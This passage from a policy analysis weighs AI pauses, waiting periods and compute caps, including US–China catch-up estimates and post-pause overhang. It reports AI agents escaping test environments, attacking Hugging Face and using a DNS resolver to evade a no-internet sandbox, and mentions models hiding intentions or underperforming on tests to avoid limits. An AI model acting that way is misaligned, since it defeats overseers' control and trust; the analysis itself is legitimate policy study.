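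The 1.9 figure also provides a rough check on the catch-up time. If a Chinese laboratory works at about 0.53 times the speed of an American one, it would need a little over 11 months to close a six-month gap. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, but one group emphasises China's dependence on American models and methods, and the other its shortage of compute. If both handicaps applied in full, catching up would take longer than a year.

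Parrack mainly concludes that if the United States used some of its lead for safety and security, it could then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. Or it could put twice as much compute as China into research, extend its lead, and use the rest of its compute for safety, security and customers.

American companies have had much more compute than their Chinese rivals for years, yet their measured lead has not clearly grown. Chinese companies seem to have made up for much of their shortage by copying. The compute advantage would therefore widen the lead only if American companies also got better at protecting their models and methods.

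Parrack also argues that compute matters apart from research speed because it determines how many AI workers a country can run. With models of equal quality, the United States could deploy about nine times as many as China. If China put half its compute into research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as one unit). If four American companies each matched China's research compute separately, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

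A country with many more AI workers could still lose if its rival's AI workers were much better. Nine copies of a weak programmer may never find a flaw that one excellent programmer finds in an hour. The argument is therefore strongest if the United States lets its rival get close or draw level, and weakest if the United States falls far behind.

Parrack considers three objections:

- *China might pool its compute while American companies remain divided.* This would hurt the research argument a great deal. If three equal Chinese laboratories merged, an American laboratory's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and by the square-root rule its research would be only 8% faster. The advantage in deployed AI would not change, because it depends on national totals.
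- *Export controls might fail.* Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which American policymakers leave loopholes in the controls and Chinese companies use them to catch up. If China doubled its compute relative to the United States, the advantage of an American laboratory would fall to 1.75 times in compute and about 1.3 times in speed. New data centres take time to build, so the United States would probably have some warning, but smuggled chips are harder to count.
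- *The United States might lose its lead by accident.* Estimates of the lead differ by several months, and rivals may have better models than they have released. Suppose American leaders planned a 12-month pause, thinking that China was six months behind and would move at half speed, when its real speed was 0.75. China would draw level after eight months and be three months ahead at the end. If the Americans then had to repeat all the work themselves, they would need another year to draw level.

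An American government could reduce the danger of an accident by watching Chinese releases closely and ending the pause early, but it would give up some of the delay. Pacing is quicker to reverse than a full stop because research staff and systems are already at work when a company needs to speed up.

### The interruptions of 2026

In 2026, frontier companies went through several real interruptions. None was a joint pause, and some stopped only sales.

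On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the flaws the researchers had found this way were minor, and that other public models could find them too. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Fable returned to general sale, while Mythos went only to American organisations that the government had approved.

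For nearly three weeks, Anthropic could not sell its best models. It kept selling the others, and the order did not require it to stop training new models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have slowed some research, but it mainly affected customers. In the catch-up model, such an interruption would hardly delay the frontier.

Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the shutdown had raised doubts about relying on American AI and created an opening for the Chinese company Zhipu. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to a Financial Times report cited by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The company was growing so fast that the loss of some customers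 would be hard to see in its total revenue.

OpenAI does seem to have gained. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic in spending by more than 70,000 American companies, based on data from Ramp, a payments company. But the suspension was probably not the main cause. *Anthropic旗舰AI模型遇冷，低成本竞品大行其道* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, cites analysts and investors who thought that since Fable's return, price and performance had mattered more to customers than political uncertainty. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 in July. The Ramp data cover only American companies, so they cannot show whether foreign customers, who had more reason to worry about another ban, moved to Chinese models.

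The same data suggest that a developer can earn a great deal without selling its most advanced model. In July, Fable accounted for 8% of the spending on Anthropic's models in Willison's breakdown, while the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%. An investor in Anthropic told the Financial Times that most users do not need a frontier model. A company that paused research but kept selling its existing models might therefore keep most of its revenue for a while. That would become harder once rivals sold models that were clearly better, or equally good and much cheaper.

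OpenAI paused training, but not sales, for two weeks in late July after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

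OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company says it expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

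During this pause, OpenAI halted training and also stopped evaluating its newest models and letting them use tools, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI decided not to restart the affected training run and planned a new one with more safeguards against such behaviour. Anthropic, which had found three escapes of its own, moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its latest model.

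No public evidence shows that rivals gained much in capability from these pauses. OpenAI's annualised revenue was up 35% in the quarter by late August, despite the first pause. Google released its Gemini 4 models in the weeks after OpenAI's second pause began, but had probably done much of the work before then. The frontier kept advancing while one leader paused, as the model would predict for a company with equal rivals close behind. But estimates of developers' leads are uncertain by months, so a two-week pause is too short to show how fast rivals were moving or what would happen if all the leaders stopped.

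Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A company that went more slowly might avoid such setbacks and finish no later. This is plausible, but extra time does not guarantee fewer accidents. The September escape came after OpenAI had spent weeks improving its security. And if careful pacing caused no overall delay, it would make development safer without slowing the frontier, so governments and safety researchers would not get the additional time that many supporters of a slowdown want.

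### Who would take over the lead?

Critics argue that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. Astral Codex Ten describes this as burning time in a race. The companies most worried about safety are the most likely to comply, so unless the pause is enforced on the others, it mainly slows the companies one would most want in the lead. Belrose adds that progress in countries outside the pause limits how long it can last. As those countries catch up, political pressure to resume grows, and the paused countries may restart in a hurry.

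The catch-up model supports part of this objection. In the first case, the company that pauses delays progress by two months but goes from two months ahead of its rival to four months behind. In the third, American developers delay progress worldwide by 18 months but finish six months behind China. Someone who considers Chinese leadership much more dangerous than American leadership could reasonably reject that trade.

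One reply is to pause only for as long as the lead lasts, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Supporters of what Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause would also wait until dangerous AI was close. Nobody knows exactly when dangerous AI is close or how long a rival would need to catch up, so a cautious version would use only part of the estimated lead. With China about a year from catching up, that might mean a six-month pause, while a single company with a rival two months behind would have only a few weeks.

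Some critics think even a small risk of falling behind is too great. In the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Brose argues that a country behind in missiles could always catch up by building more, but a country behind in AI might never catch up, because the leader would use its better AI to improve faster.

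This would be a serious danger if AI did most of the research, but the concern is less convincing for AI as it was in 2026. In August, Anthropic believed that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. A developer a few months behind would lose only part of that benefit, because it would still have slightly older AI assistants. Parrack estimates that compute alone gives American laboratories a 1.9-fold advantage, so an American company that fell slightly behind could probably recover. It could also copy its rivals, particularly if they kept releasing open-weight models. Both counterarguments weaken as AI does more of the research, and a Chinese company with a clear lead might stop publishing.

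Brose's argument also creates a problem for opponents of a pause. If a small lead in self-improving AI becomes permanent, the United States, with better models and far more compute, should already be pulling away from China. Its measured lead has not grown that way, which suggests either that self-improvement is still weak or that copying cancels it out. In both cases, a lost lead could be regained. To show otherwise, opponents would need evidence that self-improvement was about to become much stronger and that followers could no longer copy it.

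Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a lead in AI would decide. A small advantage in models does not by itself bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, it would be doubtful that the country that built it could control it. On this view, a lead of a few months is worth less than critics of a pause assume, except perhaps near the point where using it would be most dangerous.

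The objection also assumes that the present leaders are more careful than those who would replace them. Chinese open-weight releases, whose safeguards anyone can remove, are some evidence for this. But OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Parrack, so the difference may be smaller than American companies suggest. The assumption is even weaker when one American company pauses and another takes over, because the two may have similar safety practices. In that case the pause mainly hurts the company that paused, and the world gains a short delay.

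## How much delay would partial limits bring?

Most of the limits under discussion at the end of 2026 are less strict than a pause. A company might start one training run late, wait before using each new model for research, or spend less of its compute on making AI more capable. Estimates of the resulting delay range from two days to about a year. Nearly all come from one computer model, which the AI Futures Project built to forecast how fast AI will take over AI research.

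### How the model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows a single leading AI company through a loop:

1. The company has chips for experiments, chips for training, human staff, and AI that can write code.
2. Human and AI coders turn ideas into experiments. How much the company learns from each experiment depends on "research taste", which is skill at choosing what to try and interpreting the result. Coding, chips and taste together determine the company's research effort.
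3. Research effort improves the methods for building AI. Each improvement takes more effort than the last, because ideas get harder to find.
4. Better methods and more training compute produce a more capable model.
5. The new model codes faster and has better taste, so research effort rises and the loop repeats.

Extra compute has diminishing returns. The model assumes that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort if nothing else changes. Doubling the compute adds about a third to research effort, and halving it removes about a quarter. This assumption is fairly close to the square-root rule that fits Parrack's figures, under which ten times the compute would make research 3.2 times as fast. Extra coders help much less, because they soon have to wait for chips. A hundredfold increase in coding labour only roughly doubles research effort.

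Whether progress accelerates depends on the balance between steps 3 and 5. Better AI does more research, but each further gain requires more of it. If the amount of research grows faster than the amount required, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even without new chips. In some of the group's simulations, AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stops accelerating until the company gets more compute.

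The model tracks four main milestones:

- *Automated Coder:* AI can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher:* AI can replace all of the company's human researchers as well.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI:* AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, so it could do nearly all white-collar jobs.
- *Artificial superintelligence:* AI is further above the best humans than the best humans are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

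Some of the model's settings come from data, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and the rest are guesses. The group runs the model many times with different settings to get a range of outcomes and a median. It warns that the conversion from research skill to general ability, which the last two milestones depend on, is very rough.

### The estimates

Anthropic adopted two partial limits in November 2026. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said smaller-scale research would continue and that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period for all frontier developers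 of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for these measures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a research compute cap, a limit on the share of its compute that a company may spend on improving AI capabilities. It estimates how long a 15% cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

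| Limit | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
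| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. Lifland acknowledges that the figures for the longer wait are also generous, because they assume the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could still use minor upgrades immediately.

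The estimates also describe only the company that keeps to the limit. If other developers carried on, the frontier would slow by less.

### Why the delays differ so much

A six-week delay to one training run delays overall progress by only an estimated two or three days, because nearly everything else continues. Researchers keep testing ideas with the help of existing models. When the run starts, it uses methods that have had six more weeks of improvement, so the resulting model arrives late but is better than it would have been. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer, which is plausible because a new model's post-training cannot start until its pre-training has produced something to work on.

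A waiting period affects a different input, the quality of the AI that helps with research. The company still has its staff, its chips and its previous model. Suppose research goes u times as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and v times as fast with the new one. In a wait of W days, the company does work that would have taken W × u/v days with the new model. Each new model therefore costs it

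W(1 − u/v) days.

The next table applies this formula to some invented speeds.

| Research speed with the old model | Research speed with the new model | Time lost in a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2 | 9 days |
| 2 | 3 | 20 days |
| 3 | 6 | 30 days |
| 5 | 20 | 45 days |

The losses add up over successive models, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days. But the loss from each model is always less than the full wait, and it is small if the new model is only a little better than the old one. Gould and Bostock explain their result the same way, saying that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

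How much a rule slows development also depends on what a company may do during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer register each version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. A rule that also paused training would cause more delay, but annawang thinks developers would respond by submitting fewer versions for testing.

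A research compute cap reduces several inputs at once. Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute to include experiments, producing training data, training more capable models, and running AI that helps with any of these. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in this category, so a 15% cap would leave it with less than a quarter of that amount. If the company cut its experiments in proportion, research effort would fall by about 44% under the model's assumption about compute. The company would also have smaller training runs and fewer AI systems doing research.

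But the amount of compute allowed under the 15% cap would rise as total compute grows. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the AI Futures Project's analysis, assumes that compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the company would regain its original amount of research compute after about 17 months, so the cap would in effect put its compute that far behind schedule. A shorter delay in AI development, of about a year, is reasonable because the company would keep its human researchers and continue to make some progress.

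### When each limit takes effect

A cap slows research from the day it starts, even if AI contributes nothing to the work. A waiting period does little until each new model makes research much faster than the last one did. It would therefore have its largest effect after AI had taken over most research, when progress might otherwise be fastest.

This difference matters because extra time is more useful at some stages than at others. The AI Futures Project says a fixed compute limit gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. The group prefers to slow down later, which a waiting period suits better. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add very roughly 1.5 to 3 months between the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI milestones, based on Lifland's medians.

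Waiting periods have advantages besides the months of delay they add. They postpone the point at which a new model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. They may also let the public use a model before the company's own researchers can, which gives outsiders time to discover what it can do.

Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean, writing as elifland and romeo, compare the two measures in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They conclude that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two, with the cap slowing research immediately and the waiting period taking effect later. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

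They also describe a freeze, which bans doing AI research with any model above a fixed level of capability. A freeze would become stricter over time as new models moved further above that level, whereas a waiting period always lets the company use its earlier models once the wait is over.

A cap is probably the better choice if AI is about to automate research, because a waiting period brings most of its benefit by starting before that happens and continuing afterwards. But a cap is harder to enforce than a short wait, because someone has to check how a company divides its compute, and work that serves both safety and capabilities is hard to classify.

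### How reliable is the model?

The model has already failed to predict one important development. In December 2025 it predicted the full automation of coding in about 2032. Eleven months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

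The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

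Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime, they discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required a match with a much smaller acceleration in May 2026, the forecasts became slower. Some simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

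Each delay estimate compares a model run with a limit to one without, so an error in the starting date would partly cancel out. An error in how much AI speeds up research would not, and it would especially affect the estimates for waiting periods, which work only by withholding AI's help with research.

The most important assumption may be how fast AI improves at research taste. In ronbodkin's variant, AI quickly gets better at predicting whether a small experiment will also work at a large scale, because the company soon sees the result. For each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI gains 3 standard deviations of skill at this task, but only 0.5 at judging whether a good test result will mean anything in real use.

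Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the faster rate, and in February 2029 if the second skill improves at the slower rate. This 20-month difference is larger than the delay from any of the limits that Lifland or Larsen and Dean modelled. The argument for the slower rate is plausible, since AI did much worse at comparing research proposals than at running experiments, but the figure of 0.5 is only an assumption.

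The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up the design and production of chips. Partly for this reason, Lifland expected in 2025 that the change from automated coding to superintelligence would go somewhat faster than the model predicted. Companies with plenty of AI labour might also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. A compute cap would encourage this switch, so it might cause less delay than the model suggests. A shortage of good training data, which the model does not treat separately, would instead slow progress with or without a cap.

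### If AI speeds up research less than assumed

In October 2026, Google reported no significant overall acceleration of its research, so AI may speed up research less than METR estimated for Anthropic. If a new model raised research speed only from 1.1 to 1.2 times the speed without AI, a 60-day wait would delay research by five days. The AI Futures Project considers this small delay a selling point, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose a rule that would hardly affect them if they were right.

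A cap would still slow research in that case. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler theory in which AI cannot set off an acceleration through better software alone, and progress depends on compute for experiments and training. Under this theory, the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the exponential growth rate of compute halved, task length would eventually double every eight months instead of every four.

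A 15% cap would cause a one-off drop in the company's compute but would not change its long-run growth rate, because the company would get 15% of a total that was growing as fast as before. By this simpler theory, the delay would approach the 17 months that compute takes to recover, and progress would then return to its old pace. A limit on compute growth would keep adding delay for as long as it lasted.

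The estimate that a cap would bring about a year of delay does not depend much on an intelligence explosion, but it does depend on compute staying scarce and useful. The estimates for waiting periods could easily be several times too high if AI turns out to help only modestly with research.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. But the measures he has put numbers on would provide much less than the extra year or two he hoped to gain from pacing. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait produces a delay of about four months. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. It would probably require more, because the ratio of delay to wait falls as the wait gets longer, from 2.6 at 14 days to 2.1 at 60 days.

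Amodei could reply that the 60 to 90 days are a starting point and only one part of his plan, which would also let the government block dangerous training runs. That is fair, but most of the delay would then come from the parts of the plan for which he gives no numbers. A 15% cap alone would provide about a year of delay.

Lifland supports waiting periods, including Anthropic's 14 days, which he considers useful practice. He mainly disagrees with Amodei's target. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because he does not expect researchers to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing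 its lead.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. Anthropic would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is the most that six waits could provide, because each can delay progress by no more than its full length. Gould and Bostock's 37-day delay to superintelligence is less than half as long.

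Häggström also criticizes Anthropic for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. But a wait by Anthropic alone could delay the field by little more than the company's lead over its nearest rival. The same 60 to 90 days would delay the field much more if every leading developer had to wait.

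## Would progress jump when a pause ended?

A pause would stop developers from training better models, but factories could keep making chips and researchers might keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this at once. People who study AI call this build-up an overhang, and some fear that it would cancel the delay or make progress dangerously sudden.

### How large the jump could be

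Suppose that the compute available to developers grows by a factor g each year, and that better methods make each unit of compute go a times as far. After a pause of P years, the first training run could exceed the last one before the pause by a factor of

(g × a)^P

in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods.

The value of g should be the growth in the total stock of chips, not in chip sales. If sales stopped growing, the stock would still rise because factories would keep adding as many chips as before. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth in the stock at 2.6-fold, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Sales and stock grow at similar rates when sales have risen steadily for years, but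 the two rates could quickly diverge in a pause.

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which puts *a* at 2.8-fold a year.

| Growth in usable compute | Jump after a one-year pause | Jump after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year (world stock, latest year) | 7-fold | 53-fold |
| 3-fold a year (world stock, 2025) | 8-fold | 71-fold |
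| 4-fold a year (OpenAI's own compute, 2024 and 2025) | 11-fold | 125-fold |

The growth these factors describe would have happened without a pause too. At the rates in the top row, a sevenfold increase is one year of normal progress, so a full rebound would only return the frontier to where it would have been. The danger is that a year or two of progress might arrive within a few months, leaving safety researchers little time to study the models in between.

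The capacity to run AI agents could jump, as well as training runs. Li estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide in a year, much faster than raw computing power. After a one-year pause, a company could have several times as many agents to put to work on research, even before it had trained a new model.

### Why the jump may be smaller

Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, especially if it also stopped the experiments that use much of companies' research compute. If the exponential growth rate of efficiency halved, a would fall from 2.8 to about 1.7, and the one-year jump from sevenfold to just over fourfold. Some progress would continue even under strict rules. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, they might still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways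 to run models.

Chip orders might also fall during a pause. If sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the past year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If sales then stayed flat, the total would grow 1.6-fold in the first year of a pause and 2.2-fold over two years. If sales halved, it would grow only 1.3-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold over two years.

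The way companies pay for chips makes a fall plausible. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, be more than their combined operating cash flow. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, who lose money if data centres stand empty or go out of date. A pause would give those lenders a reason to hesitate to lend.

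But companies would still need chips to serve existing models. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. Chip orders would therefore probably hold up during a pause of six months or a year. In a longer pause, lenders would have more reason to doubt that better models were coming.

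Developers would also need time to use what had built up, because once the pause ended they would have to take chips away from paying customers, replace staff who had left and complete a new pre-training run. Epoch AI assumes that chips take three to six months to go from sale to operation, and estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. This lag exists with or without a pause, so it hardly affects the size of the jump, but chips would keep coming into service for months after orders stopped.

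### Did other technologies catch up after a pause?

The main historical study is AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which Jeffrey Heninger published in 2023. His short answer was no. He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress from a 135-entry database of costs and production and from 21 case studies of sudden advances. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. Where he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later made fully legal again.

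The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

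Fibre-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, but for a different reason. Their progress paused because the next generation needed three design changes at once, when most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology whose inputs keep improving.

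The United States banned alcohol under Prohibition from 1920 until its repeal in 1933. Industrial methods improved greatly during that time, and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after repeal than before Prohibition, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

He also points out that people rarely expect overhang in other technologies. American nuclear plants were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates think looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, but nobody predicts the millionfold drop that the old trend would imply.

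Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, though he still considers overhang plausible enough to worry about. Many of the several hundred graphs show similar or slower growth after a pause, but the evidence is limited because few technologies have faced an outside halt that was later fully lifted. The land speed record is the best test among those that have, and it showed some catching up.

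That case differs from AI in two ways. Fast cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a halt to record attempts did nothing to slow engine development. AI companies are the main customers for AI chips, so a pause would slow chip development and make a rebound smaller. But hardly anyone spent much on land speed records, which helps explain why drivers took so long to use jet engines. AI companies would have far more money and reason to use new chips at once, which would make a rebound larger. The history is still a good reason not to assume a full rebound, but it is little help in estimating how large one would be.

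### Could a temporary pause become indefinite?

Heninger suggests that examples are lacking partly because governments seldom lift bans completely. The coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. When a ban ends, stricter rules often remain, as they did after the pause on recombinant DNA experiments.

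Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*), argued in 2023 that fear of a jump could keep a pause in place. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump people would expect when it ended, so governments might extend it repeatedly or lift it only very slowly. Developers would also struggle to prove that a new model was safe, since it might hide its intentions during testing. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that, for these or other reasons, legal limits would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought this would probably do more harm than good, partly because enforcing the limits as computing got cheaper could require worldwide surveillance.

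His best example is Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident. The moratorium was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. His example of nuclear testing fits less well, because it shows that a moratorium can collapse before it becomes permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. They signed a treaty against tests above ground in 1963.

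AI companies in 2026 would also have much more money at stake than any of the groups in Barnett's examples, and would press hard for a pause to end. His argument is strongest if governments can choose only between a full ban and no limits. It also conflicts with the fear that a jump in progress would cancel the delay, because there is no jump if the pause never ends. Both problems would arise if people kept extending a long pause out of fear until it suddenly broke down.

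### Ways to limit the rebound

The simplest remedy is to lift the pause in stages. If developers had a year of progress stored and released it evenly over the following two years, AI would advance at 1.5 times its normal pace instead of jumping. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a full pause, then allowing capabilities research to use a small share of compute, and adjusting that share as auditors measure how capable the models are.

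In the group's example, companies could use 5% of their compute for this research. Larsen and Dean's example company used 64% before any limit. If its total compute grew 2.6-fold a year during a two-year pause, 5% of the new total would be about half the compute it previously used for research. The added chips would then cause no jump, though unused methods still could. The scheme depends on honest measurement, and the group acknowledges that companies might make their models underperform in tests to avoid tighter limits.

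Governments could also stop the chips from building up. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* proposes banning new AI chips and chip factories, and letting capabilities rise slowly through better methods. A disadvantage is that very large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot follow. Better methods also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought still leans towards limiting chips first, because governments could later allow more chips but would find it very hard to destroy factories and data centres they had already permitted.

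The opposite approach is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It restricts better methods but lets compute keep growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that if the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take two weeks, and that if it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

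To deter violations of the agreement, Plan A gives the United States and China the means to disable each other's compute. American companies would put nearly all their data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would work only while China kept sending encrypted permission. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and depend on American permission in the same way. A country that detected a violation would withhold permission and destroy the other side's data centres.

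Forethought doubts this would work. Detecting a violation or destroying the chips might take days, by which time the violator could have a decisive advantage or have copied its models elsewhere. The country that had kept the agreement would also have to decide to act, knowing it would probably lose its own data centres in return. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could mean most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, but this would require governments to trust AI with the kind of decision the agreement is meant to keep under human control.

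Such extreme measures matter mainly for long international agreements. Much less compute would build up during a pause of a year or two, and governments could control most of the rebound by limiting how companies used that compute.

### The delay that remains

The size of the jump determines how much of the delay would last. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g × a each year, a jump of size J gives back log J / log(g × a) years of progress. The lasting delay is therefore

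P − log J / log(g × a).

The next table uses 2.6 for g and 2.8 for a. It assumes that every developer pauses and that governments then lift all limits at once.

| During the pause | Jump after one year | Lasting delay | Jump after two years | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods grow as usual | 7.3-fold | None | 53-fold | None |
| Methods improve at half the usual rate | 4.4-fold | 3 months | 19-fold | 6 months |
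| Half-rate methods, flat chip sales | 2.7-fold | 6 months | 6.2-fold | 13 months |
| Half-rate methods, chip sales halved | 2.2-fold | 7 months | 4.5-fold | 15 months |
| Half-rate methods, no new chips | 1.7-fold | 9 months | 2.8-fold | 18 months |

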